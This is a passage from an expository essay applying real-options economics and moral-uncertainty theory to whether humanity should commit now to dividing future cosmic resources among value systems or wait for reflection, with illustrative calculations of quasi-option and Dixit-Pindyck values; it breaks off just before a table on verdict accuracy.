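# Dividing future resources now or later: a real-options analysis when the chance may expire

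## The choice between dividing now and waiting

People who disagree about what matters may be able to agree, well ahead of time, on how much of the far future each set of values will shape. Such an agreement is a division, which allocates shares of future resources among value systems or the parties who hold them. A commitment fixes a division now and is difficult or impossible to undo. Deferral leaves the shares open so that someone can choose them later with better information. But a division is possible only during a certain period, the window, which may close before anyone has finished thinking. Economists study choices like this, in which one action is irreversible and the other keeps the choice open, as real options.

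### What there is to divide

The resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually use. *If the stars were given out today*, an essay that takes most of its figures from a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses an estimate of 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, the part that anything leaving Earth could still influence. Claims on these resources might be permits to capture some of the Sun's energy or titles to individual stars. Both examples come from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

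A division can give whole galaxies to different groups instead of splitting each one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a scenario in which a majority with common-sense values builds its utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, takes all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets nearly everything it wanted. The forum essay *Stratified Utopia* extends the idea to a series of shells around the Earth, with the inner shells for values that human-scale quantities can satisfy and the outer ones for values for which more resources are always useful. It lists several ways this could happen, including markets, war, negotiation and a single ruler with mixed motives, and puts the likelihood of something like it at about 5%. The arrangement depends on the two sides wanting different things, because if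 both want as many galaxies as possible, every galaxy one side gains is a loss to the other.

Distance is a physical reason to divide resources early. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light-years across. The furthest delegates would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to travel back. He concludes that the easiest time to divide is before the first self-replicating probes leave, though he doubts that the goals of complex digital agents would stay fixed for billions of years afterward.

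The window for dividing resources could close if expansion starts, if one party grows strong enough to take everything, or if one party becomes so confident of winning that it no longer has a reason to share. The fallback is whatever happens after the window closes without a division.

### One uncertain decider, or several rival parties

The decider may be a single person or institution that is unsure which values are right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty and measure it with credences. A credence of 0.6 in a theory means 60% confidence that it is true. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe Jane, who intends to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Nobody opposes Jane, so her only difficulty is that she does not know which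 theory is true.

Rival parties can face the same choice even if neither doubts its own values. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, race against animal welfarists, who would remove most wild habitat to prevent the suffering in it. Each side has an even chance of winning everything, which is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, so each expects 50. Under a compromise, the welfarists would remove only the animals that the ecologists care about least, and keep some copies of everything for diversity. Tomasik supposes that this could be worth about 60 to each side with certainty, which would give both a reason to prefer it to the race.

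Jane would set the shares by her credence in each theory and by how much good each theory attributes to extra money. Parties to a bargain set them by leverage, which is their ability to secure a share given what each side would get without a bargain. Tomasik accepts the unattractive consequence that the more powerful get more of what they want. Jane is better placed once she learns which theory is true, but two parties who learn which of them would win a contest may lose the basis for their agreement. A government can face both situations at once if it doubts its own values while bargaining with a rival.

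### The case for waiting, and a challenge to it

The common view is that large, lasting decisions should wait for reflection. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have argued for a "long reflection". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* describes this as a long period in which humanity, having reduced existential risk (the risk of losing its whole future) to an acceptable level, works out what is of value before arranging the universe's resources accordingly. Ord suggests centuries or more, other writers have suggested tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once spoke of perhaps a million.

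The argument is that present values may be mistaken, and an irreversible project would make the mistake permanent. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) notes that many past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look dystopian to modern readers. It argues that today's designs will probably look no better in time, and recommends that society keep a wide variety of futures possible. The forum entry also records an objection that measures to reduce existential risk can themselves use up options, so history may not divide neatly into a stage for safety and a later one for choosing.

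Forethought's March 2026 paper on agreements accepts much of the case for waiting but argues that it overlooks agreements that happen "early, or never". These are possible only while the parties do not know how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only before lightning strikes the house. Similarly, the United States and China might agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise come to dominate. Once one of them has pulled ahead, it has little reason to sign.

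The paper's author is unsure whether anyone could enforce such a bargain between great powers in practice, but is more hopeful than not. For private deals, the author suggests safeguards, such as letting a person stake no more than perhaps 10% of a future claim.

This challenge applies much more strongly to rival parties than to Jane. Rival parties can insure each other while neither knows who will come out ahead, so they can lose the chance to make a deal just by learning more. Jane is deciding alone and has nobody to insure against. She loses her chance only if something outside her deliberation intervenes, such as someone else seizing the resources. If there is no such threat, the insurance argument gives her no reason to hurry.

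### Why divide at all

A decider who is 60% confident in one theory could allocate all the resources according to that theory. Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory. *Stratified Utopia* points out that under this rule, a credence of 51% in a theory would be enough to allocate the entire cosmos according to it.

Diminishing returns are an economic reason to divide resources between theories rather than give them all to the likelier one. If a theory places most value on a flourishing human civilisation, the first galaxy may secure nearly all of that value and the thousandth may add almost nothing. A decision-maker can then move some resources from the likelier theory to its rival, losing little if the likelier theory is true and gaining a lot if the rival is.

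The reason disappears when value is linear, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much. Kaczmarek and colleagues show this with Jane's donations, and Harry Lloyd uses the same numbers in a paper for the Happier Lives Institute. Suppose Jane has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory with the ratio reversed. If she gives d percent to deworming, her donations are worth 100 + 4d on the first theory and 500 − 4d on the second. Weighting each by its credence gives 260 + 0.8d, which is highest at d = 100. A 60/40 split scores 308, and giving everything to deworming scores 340. Choosing the option with the highest weighted average is called maximising expected choiceworthiness, and under linear values it gives Jane no reason to split unless the two sides tie.

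Increasing returns give an agent an even stronger reason to gamble. Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the available matter is then worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so the agent prefers a 50% chance of getting it all to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people who become vastly richer will spend most of the extra on whichever of their preferences is slowest to saturate, and that reflection aided by advanced AI could make linear views more common. It also predicts that two linear views that do not discount the future would gain little from trading with each other, unless a single use of resources served both. The assumption that values have diminishing returns could therefore fail when resources are largest.

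Kaczmarek and colleagues defend dividing with an argument that does not depend on diminishing returns. They start from the intuition, which they call Proportionality, that a person with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. They observe that some large philanthropists already appear to give roughly this way. To explain the intuition, they imagine a marketplace in which a representative of each theory owns a share of the person's money equal to her credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or contract with one another. When they have nothing to trade, as in Jane's case, the money is split proportionally.

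Contracts can improve on a proportional split. Suppose one theory favours a charity that raises the number of births and the other favours a charity that lowers it. Under each theory, a full donation is worth 10 if it goes to the favoured charity and −10 if it goes to the opposing one. With equal credences, the proportional split is worth 0 under both theories. A full donation to malaria nets is worth 3 under both, so the theories' two representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

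The proposal has limits that matter for dividing the cosmos. Its authors say the intuition is strongest when each theory's favoured use neither helps nor hinders the other's, and when both theories treat the decision as unusually important. A division of galaxies surely meets the second condition, but it may fail the first, because an animal welfarist could regard a galaxy of preserved wild ecosystems as actively harmful. The authors also say their doubts about maximising expected choiceworthiness are a reason to take alternatives seriously, but are not fatal to that approach.

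### A small example

The following numbers are invented for illustration and estimate nothing. A single decider has a credence of 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B, and one of the two is true. Resources count for something only in the hands of the true theory, where a share s is worth √s. The whole is therefore worth 1 and a quarter is worth 0.5, a simple form of diminishing returns. If A receives s and B the rest, the expected value is

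0.6√s + 0.4√(1 − s).

At the best division, giving A slightly more would add as much expected value as taking the same amount from B would remove. This requires 0.6/√s = 0.4/√(1 − s), so A's share is (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times B's. A gets about 69% and B about 31%, and the expected value is √0.52, or about 0.721.

If the window closes first, one side takes everything. Each side is equally likely to win, whichever theory is true, so the winner is the right side half the time and this fallback is worth 0.5. The table compares these outcomes with other divisions, and its last column shows what each would be worth if value were linear.

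| Outcome | Value if A is true | Value if B is true | Expected value | Expected value if linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 69% to A | 0.832 | 0.555 | 0.721 | 0.538 |
| 60% to A (proportional) | 0.775 | 0.632 | 0.718 | 0.520 |
| 50% to A | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| Fallback | – | – | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With square-root value, the proportional split lowers the decider's expected value by only 0.003 compared with the best division, so the choice between the two rules hardly matters. With linear value, the same split lowers it by 0.08, and dividing at all is a mistake for anyone who maximises expected value. The best division changes quickly between these cases. If a share s were worth s to the power 0.9, the best division would give A about 98%.

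The calculation also assumes that the decider can compare values across theories, since it counts complete success as equally valuable whichever theory is true. If complete success under B were worth twice as much as under A, the best share for A would fall from 69% to 36%, with no change in the credences. Many philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a moral theory made up only of permissions and prohibitions and another that only ranks outcomes as better or worse, and ask what common scale could fit both. Their marketplace does not need a common scale, because doubling every value on one theory's scale leaves the bargain unchanged, but every expected value calculated from the running example does.

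On these terms, committing now is worth 0.721. A decider who waits, learns for certain which theory is true and can still commit can give that theory all the resources and obtain 1, which is 0.279 more than by committing now. If the chance has expired, the decider is left with 0.5, which is 0.221 less.

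## The option value of waiting

In the running example, committing to the best division now is worth 0.721 and the fallback is worth 0.5. Committing is the better choice under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares acting with not acting, because it gains 0.221. But the decider could also wait, learn and divide later, and an irreversible commitment that is better than never acting can still be worse than acting later.

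Zhao, in *Real Options and Environmental Economics*, gives an example. A project costs $84 and will return either $5 or $15 a year indefinitely, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the average return of $10 a year is worth $100 today, so investing now has an expected net value of $16. If the planner waits a year, she learns which return the project will have. She invests if it is $15 a year, which is worth $150 and leaves a profit of $66, but not if it is $5 a year, which is worth only $50. Discounted by one year, an even chance of a $66 profit makes waiting worth $30 today. Waiting is better because it lets her avoid a project that would have lost $34. She prefers to wait even though she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average result.

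### From wild land to factories

Economists first worked out this idea for wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that a planner could develop now or later but never restore. They showed that a planner who expects to learn what the wilderness is worth should value preserving it for now more than a planner who ignores that prospect. They called the difference quasi-option value. Claude Henry called it option value in his paper on the same problem, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

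The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, simplifies the model to one forest. A planner waits to learn whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. If it does, continuing to preserve the forest yields 320 and clearing it for farmland yields 140. If the information is worth little, preserving the forest yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. The planner can therefore get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second. Someone who committed at the start to preserving the forest forever would get only 60 in the second case, and someone who cleared it at the start could never get 320.

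Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, brought the earlier work into a single framework. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, summarise his explanation that a planner who leaves the land undeveloped can still act on what she learns, but once she has developed it, the same information has no economic value.

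Investment economists developed a similar idea separately. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied an irreversible project whose benefits and cost both change randomly. In their simulations, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost, under reasonable assumptions. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this work to a wide audience in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared an investment opportunity to a call option, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that builds a factory loses its option to build later, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the cost of building. Similarly, someone who commits to a division gives up the option of choosing a different one after more reflection.

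### Four values in two periods

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) puts the environmental and investment approaches into one two-period model. In period 1, the decider either acts (x₁ = 1) or does not (x₁ = 0). Acting is irreversible, so if x₁ = 1, then x₂ = 1. If she does not act, she can choose x₂ in period 2. Between the periods she may learn θ, an unknown that affects what her choices are worth. The total value over both periods is u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂, θ).

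In the running example, acting means committing to a division, and θ represents which theory is true. Nothing of value happens before reflection ends, so u₁ is 0. In Traeger's model the decider accepts or rejects a single project, while in the running example a decider who waits can choose any shares.

The value of acting now does not depend on what she might have learned later. It is V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)], where E stands for the expected value, and in the example it is 0.721. The value of not acting now depends on what she will be able to do in period 2, and Traeger distinguishes three cases:

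- If she can never act later, not acting is worth Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]. In the example this is the fallback, 0.5.
- If she can act later but learns nothing in the meantime, it is worth Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)], where she chooses x₂ to make the expected value as high as possible. She would choose the same 69/31 division as before, worth 0.721.
- If she can act later and learns θ first, it is worth Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]. With perfect reflection she gives everything to the true theory, so this is 1.

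Vᵖ(0) and Vˡ(0) differ only in the order of maximizing and averaging. Without learning, the decider must make the single choice with the highest average value. If she learns first, she can make the best choice in each case, and the average is taken over the values of those choices. This average can never be lower than the value without learning, because she could always ignore what she has learned.

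Four quantities follow from these values. The figures in the table are for the invented example, calculated assuming perfect reflection, no cost of delay and no risk that the window closes.

| Quantity | Definition | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value (NPV) | V(1) − Vⁿ(0) | 0.721 − 0.500 = 0.221 |
| Simple option value (SOV) | Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) | 0.721 − 0.500 = 0.221 |
| Quasi-option value (QOV) | Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) | 1.000 − 0.721 = 0.279 |
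| Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) | max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)} | 1.000 − 0.721 = 0.279 |

Net present value is the gain from acting now compared with never acting. The simple option value is the value of being able to act later, leaving aside anything the decision-maker might learn. The quasi-option value is what learning adds once she has postponed the decision. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the extra value of being able to wait and act with better information, rather than having to act now or never.

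### Are the two option values the same?

The quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value are both 0.279 in the table, but economists argued for several years about whether they are always equal. Fisher argued that they are in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (working paper 1997, published 2000). He reasoned that the option to postpone has value only because the decider will learn something, and that the information has value only because she can postpone. If the two values were the same, environmental economists could borrow results from the much larger literature on investment.

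His proof subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the terms that appear in both. This works if the decider would wait whether or not she expected to learn anything, but it can fail if she would act at once when she didn't expect to learn.

In Dixit and Pindyck's example, a widget factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period indefinitely. A widget sells for 200 now, but from the next period the price will be either 100 or 300 forever, with equal probability. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through the example at an interest rate of 10%. Building now has a net present value of 600. Building next period without learning the price first is worth 545, because losing a period of sales outweighs the benefit of paying the cost later. Waiting to see the price, and building only if it rises, is worth 773.

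The quasi-option value is the value of postponing with learning (773) minus the value of postponing without learning (545), which is 227 when calculated from unrounded figures. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 773 minus the value of building at once (600), which is what a firm with a now-or-never choice would do. The difference is 173.

Mensink and Requate (2005) explained the gap in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent* by splitting the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from acting later without learning anything. In Traeger's notation, the pure postponement value is Vᵖ(0) − V(1), or equivalently SOV − NPV. For the widget factory it is about −55. In the running example it is 0.721 − 0.721 = 0, so the two option values coincide.

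Aslaksen and Synnestvedt argued that Fisher and his critics, Mensink and Requate, had different situations in mind. Fisher was thinking of preservation, where a planner who expected to learn nothing would still leave the land alone in the first period. His critics were thinking of a firm that would invest at once if it expected to learn nothing. The two option values are equal in the preservation case, provided that both use the same baseline for what happens without the project. According to the 2015 paper on the finance framework, Fisher (2005) conceded in a one-page reply that the values are equal only in special cases.

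Traeger gives the relation for every case:

DPOV = QOV + SOV − [NPV]₊ − [Vˡ(0) − V(1)]₋

Here [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and [x]₋ means x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. In the running example this gives 0.279 + 0.221 − 0.221 − 0 = 0.279. Traeger interprets the quasi-option value as the value of learning, given that the decider has postponed, and the Dixit-Pindyck value as the net value of postponing, given that she will learn. The algebra settles the dispute, but the terminology is still confusing. The OECD chapter separates the two concepts at the start and then treats them as the same in its conclusion.

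### Two rules for deciding

The usual rule is to act if the net present value is positive. Traeger shows how to correct this rule with either option value, and both corrections lead to the same decision.

A decider who uses the quasi-option value (QOV) should act now only if the net present value (NPV) exceeds the QOV plus the simple option value (SOV). In the running example, the NPV of 0.221 is less than 0.279 + 0.221 = 0.5, so she should wait. The comparison includes the SOV because she can still commit later, even if she learns nothing, so postponing does not give up the whole NPV.

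Leaving out the simple option value can lead the decider to commit when she should wait. Suppose that in the running example her credence in theory A is 0.9 instead of 0.6. The best division is then worth about 0.906, so the net present value and the simple option value are both 0.406. Learning adds only 0.094, because she is already nearly sure. If she compared the net present value with the value of learning alone, she would commit now, even though waiting is worth 1 and committing only 0.906.

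The decider should wait if the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive. If it is zero, she should act now when the net present value is positive and never act otherwise. In the running example, the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.279, so she should wait.

The two option values differ once delay makes a division worth less. Suppose a division made later is worth 10% or 30% less than the same division made now, perhaps because resources go unused in the meantime, while the fallback is still worth 0.5. The net present value of committing now stays at 0.221, and the other figures change as follows.

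| | No loss from delay | 10% loss | 30% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing without learning, Vᵖ(0) | 0.721 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Postponing and learning, Vˡ(0) | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| Simple option value | 0.221 | 0.149 | 0.005 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.279 | 0.251 | 0.195 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 0.279 | 0.179 | 0 |
| Better choice | Wait | Wait | Commit now |

If delay reduces a division's value by 30%, learning would still help someone who had postponed, so the quasi-option value is positive. But postponing is worth only 0.7, less than the 0.721 from committing now, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. The Dixit-Pindyck value reaches zero when delay reduces a division's value by about 28%.

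The 2015 finance paper favors the Dixit-Pindyck value for practical work. It objects that the quasi-option value gives bad advice when used alone, and that adding the simple option value only gives the value of waiting. For example, the widget factory's quasi-option value would stay the same even if first-period sales were much more profitable. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value is the more direct guide to a decision, but finds the quasi-option value more useful for showing where the gain comes from. This helps when deciding how to divide resources, because it separates the benefit of reflection from the losses from delay.

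The value of waiting, 1, already includes the gain from learning, so adding either option value to it, such as the 0.279, would count that gain twice. The OECD chapter makes the same point by quoting a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who say that someone who already knows the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

There is little evidence about how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that the option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. The chapter also describes a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. On average, the compensation they required for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they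 would pay for an improvement. The survey was small, and both studies concern facts about a particular place, so they are a poor guide to how much anyone would gain from reflecting on values.

### An older meaning of option value

Environmental economists also use "option value" in an older sense, which Cicchetti and Freeman developed in 1971. It applies to things people might want to use later, such as a national park. The option price is the most people would pay now to be sure they can use the park later. The expected consumer surplus is the average benefit they would get from using the park beyond what they pay to use it. Option value in this sense is the option price minus the expected consumer surplus.

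Suppose someone has a 50% chance of wanting to visit a park, and if she does, a visit would be worth $100 more to her than it costs. Her expected surplus is $50. The option value is $5 if she would pay up to $55 now to guarantee access, and −$5 if she would pay only $45.

Fisher describes this older concept as static and related to risk aversion, and notes that it can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value is never negative and does not require risk aversion. It comes from deciding later with better information, while the park visitor's option value does not depend on anyone learning anything before deciding.

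In the running example, waiting has value even without diminishing returns. If value were linear in resources, the best commitment would be to give everything to theory A, which is worth 0.6. Waiting and learning would still be worth 1, so the quasi-option value would be 0.4, compared with 0.279 under square-root value. With diminishing returns, dividing the resources partly protects the decider against being wrong, so she gains less from learning which theory is true.

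### When waiting has no option value

Waiting has an advantage over acting now only if the act is irreversible, the uncertainty is likely to shrink, and the decider can still act later.

If the decider could change the division at no cost, she could choose 69/31 now and give everything to the true theory once she knew which it was. Choosing now would then be worth 1, the same as waiting. Traeger's formula for the quasi-option value would still give 0.279, because it measures only what learning adds after postponement. Hanemann's version also subtracts what learning adds after acting. The subtracted amount is zero when the act is irreversible, but here it would also be 0.279, so waiting would have no advantage.

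Irreversibility can also be partial. In the OECD chapter's example, a cleared forest grows back looking much like the original, but with different ecological features. A decider might also commit only part of the resources, and the theory is less simple in such cases. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions needed to change when a planner could develop any proportion of the land instead of all or none. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning is a reason to keep more options open in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but that it may not be when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

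If the decider learns nothing from reflection, postponing is worth 0.721, the same as committing now. The quasi-option value is then zero, and even a small loss from delay makes committing better. The decider may well learn something from reflecting on values but not the full truth, which would make the gain smaller than 0.279.

Waiting has quasi-option value here only if the decider can choose different shares later. Suppose that a decider who waits can only accept or reject the same 69/31 division. Accepting is worth 0.832 if she learns that A is true and 0.555 if she learns that B is true. Both are better than the fallback of 0.5, so she accepts the division either way. The quasi-option value is zero because what she learns doesn't change her decision.

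Waiting can be irreversible too, because if the window closes while the decider is still reflecting, she is left with the fallback no matter what she has learned. The OECD chapter describes a similar problem with climate change, where postponing controls avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming to continue. The 0.279 advantage of waiting in the running example assumes that the window will certainly stay open, and any chance that it will close reduces that advantage.

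## The value of moral reflection

In the running example, waiting to learn which theory is true is worth 0.279 more than committing now. This difference is the quasi-option value from the previous section. The calculation assumes that reflection ends in a certain and correct verdict and that whoever controls the resources acts on it. Neither assumption is likely to hold fully in practice, and the value of reflection drops quickly when they don't.

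### What moral information is worth

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, define moral information as anything that should lead a person who comes to possess it to change her beliefs, or her confidence in them, about some fundamental moral proposition. Arguments, intuitions and experiences can all count. Decision analysts already have a formula for the value of empirical information, such as a weather forecast, and MacAskill and his co-authors apply it to morality:

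value of moral information = expected value of the best decision with the information − expected value of the best decision without it

In the running example this is the same 0.279.

In the main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give. Every $100 given to the Against Malaria Foundation produces one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in very good health, so the whole sum would produce 100,000 QALYs. Every $100 given to campaigns against battery cages lets 3,800 hens live cage-free for about a year each. She thinks there is a 99% chance that this has no moral value and a 1% chance that it is worth a hundredth of a QALY per hen. If the hens do matter, giving the whole sum to the campaigns is worth 3.8 million QALYs. Because she gives that only a 1% chance, the expected value is 38,000 QALYs, so she funds the malaria charity.

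Suppose she could find out for certain whether the hens matter. She would have a 99% chance of learning that they do not and making the same grant as before, and a 1% chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million QALYs. The information is therefore worth 37,000 QALYs, which the malaria charity could produce for $3.7 million. If the research money had to come out of the same $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million of it, or 27%.

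The same method can put a limit on how long to reflect. Sophie can either become a lawyer and support her extended family, or work for a charity and save a hundred lives abroad. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they matter equally. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen years of a forty-year working life studying ethics if that would settle the question. This is a maximum, not a recommendation, since a few years might teach her most of what she needs. They add that the limit is lower if people achieve more towards the end of their careers, because those are the years she would lose to long study.

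The value of information grows in proportion to the stakes. The size of the far future therefore makes reflection enormously valuable in absolute terms, but it raises the value of committing now by the same factor, so it does not change which option is better.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal decision-maker never lowers her expected utility by getting free information before she chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson. An even earlier proof appears in Frank Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note he wrote in the 1920s and left unpublished.

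Suppose that one of the hypotheses H₁, H₂, … is true, that act j has utility uᵢⱼ if Hᵢ is true, and that an experiment will have one of the results E₁, E₂, …. A person who acts now can expect

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)uᵢⱼ

If she sees the result first, she can pick the best act for each result, and can expect

Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ|Eₖ)uᵢⱼ

By Bayes' theorem, P(Eₖ)P(Hᵢ|Eₖ) equals P(Hᵢ)P(Eₖ|Hᵢ). Let f(j,k) be Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)P(Eₖ|Hᵢ)uᵢⱼ, the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is Eₖ. Acting now is worth maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k), and looking first is worth Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k). Choosing the best act for each result cannot give a lower total than choosing one act for all results. The totals are equal only if a single act would be best whatever the result.

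The theorem has several conditions, most of which Skyrms states in *The Value of Knowledge*. The information must be free, and getting it must not change the state of the world or the acts available. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it can't be used later. Waiting to divide resources fails this condition if the chance to divide them can expire in the meantime.

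The decision-maker must also be certain that she will respond correctly to what she learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. This prisoner has good reason to avoid the experiment, as does a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions and then always picks the worst act.

Moral reflection often involves only thought, with no new observation. Skyrms shows that the theorem can still hold if the person reflecting regards the coming change in her beliefs as learning. This means that if she were told now that she would end up with a credence of 0.8 in a theory, she would adopt that credence at once. Her present credence must then equal the average of the credences she might end up with. Graves proves in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that the evidence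 doesn't have to be certain either.

*Can free evidence be bad?* shows, however, that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible theories of how such people should decide. This matters for ethics because few people could say whether their credence in a moral theory is 0.6 or 0.7. The theorem also requires the decision-maker to be certain that she will maximise expected utility. Someone who doubts whether that is the right way to choose cannot be certain that she will do it.

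### Why normative inquiry is hard to justify

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, finds it hard to build a theory on which learning what we ought to do helps us do it, although it seems obvious that it should.

His main example is Rita, who owns a sticker worth 32 to her. She can keep it or stake it on a fair coin toss that pays either a mug worth 96 or nothing. She gives equal credence to two theories of rational choice. Under expected utility theory, the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it. Under a risk-averse alternative, she should square the probability of winning the mug before multiplying it by the mug's value. This makes the gamble worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24, so she should keep the sticker. An oracle offers to tell her for free which theory is correct.

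If Rita asks, she will gamble if expected utility theory is correct and keep the sticker if it is not. Before she hears the answer, asking gives her a one-quarter chance of 96, a one-quarter chance of nothing and a one-half chance of 32. The expected utility of asking is 40, and its risk-averse value is (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-averse value | Average of the two | Average using each theory only where it is true |
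|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Asking scores lower than gambling under both theories, and so also on their average, which someone maximising expected choiceworthiness would use. Any rule that ranks one option above another whenever all the theories under consideration do will also rank gambling above asking. Russell concludes that the argument in MacAskill and colleagues' book, which assumes that people should maximise expected choiceworthiness, does not hold in general.

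He suggests a fix that ignores how each theory values cases in which that theory is false, as shown in the last column. If expected utility theory is correct, asking leads Rita to gamble, which is worth 48. If the risk-averse theory is correct, asking leads her to keep the sticker, which is worth 32. The average is 40, so she should ask.

The running example depends on the same repair. Waiting for a perfect verdict gives everything to the side theory A favors with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4, so it is worth 0.6 by A's standards. By theory B's standards it is worth 0.4. Weighting these values by the decider's credences gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is less than the 0.721 from committing now. Waiting is worth 1 only if she judges each outcome by the theory that is true in that case. That seems reasonable, since A's standards are no guide to what matters if A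 is false.

But Russell shows that the repair creates a problem. Rico is undecided between the same two theories and can either take 23 for certain or accept a gamble. If expected utility theory is correct, the gamble also yields 23. If the risk-averse theory is correct, it yields 32 if a first coin lands tails, and either 96 or nothing, depending on a second coin, if the first lands heads. Before the tosses, the gamble has a risk-averse value of 22, so Rico should take the 23. After he sees the first coin, the gamble is worth 24 if it landed heads and 32 if it landed tails, so he would accept it either way. Looking at the coin would therefore lead him to choose an option that he now considers worse, so he should refuse to look even though looking is free.

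If this kind of risk aversion might be rational, nobody can consistently value both normative and empirical information in every case. Russell does not know which principle to give up. In a footnote, he adds that the conflict need not arise when theories disagree only about how valuable outcomes are, as theories A and B do. This exception does not cover a decision-maker who is also unsure how much risk a civilisation should take with its whole future.

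### When the verdict may be wrong

Reflection on a controversial moral question is unlikely to end in certainty. MacAskill and colleagues rework the foundation example, assuming that the weight of philosophical argument is right only 90% of the time. It then has a 10.8% chance of favouring the hens, mostly through false positives, because the foundation's head starts with only 1% credence in the idea. A favourable verdict would raise her credence to 8.3%, which is enough to change the grant, and the research is worth about $2.3 million. Its value falls to $298,860 at 75% reliability and to zero at 70%, because at 70% even a favourable verdict would leave her credence at 2.3% and she would still fund the malaria charity.

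In the running example, suppose that reflection produces a verdict for A or B that is right 80% of the time, whichever theory is true. This figure, like the others in the example, is invented for illustration.

1. The chance of a verdict for A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, which leaves 0.44 for a verdict for B.
2. After a verdict for A, the decider's credence in A is 0.48/0.56, or about 0.857. After a verdict for B, her credence in B is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.727.
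3. She then chooses the best division for her new credences. After a verdict for A, she gives A about 97%, which is worth 0.8690. After a verdict for B, she gives B about 88%, which is worth 0.7767.
4. The average is 0.56 × 0.8690 + 0.44 × 0.7767 = 0.828. Committing now is worth 0.721, so the verdict is worth 0.107.

The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy. Its last column assumes that value is linear in resources, which makes committing now worth 0.6.

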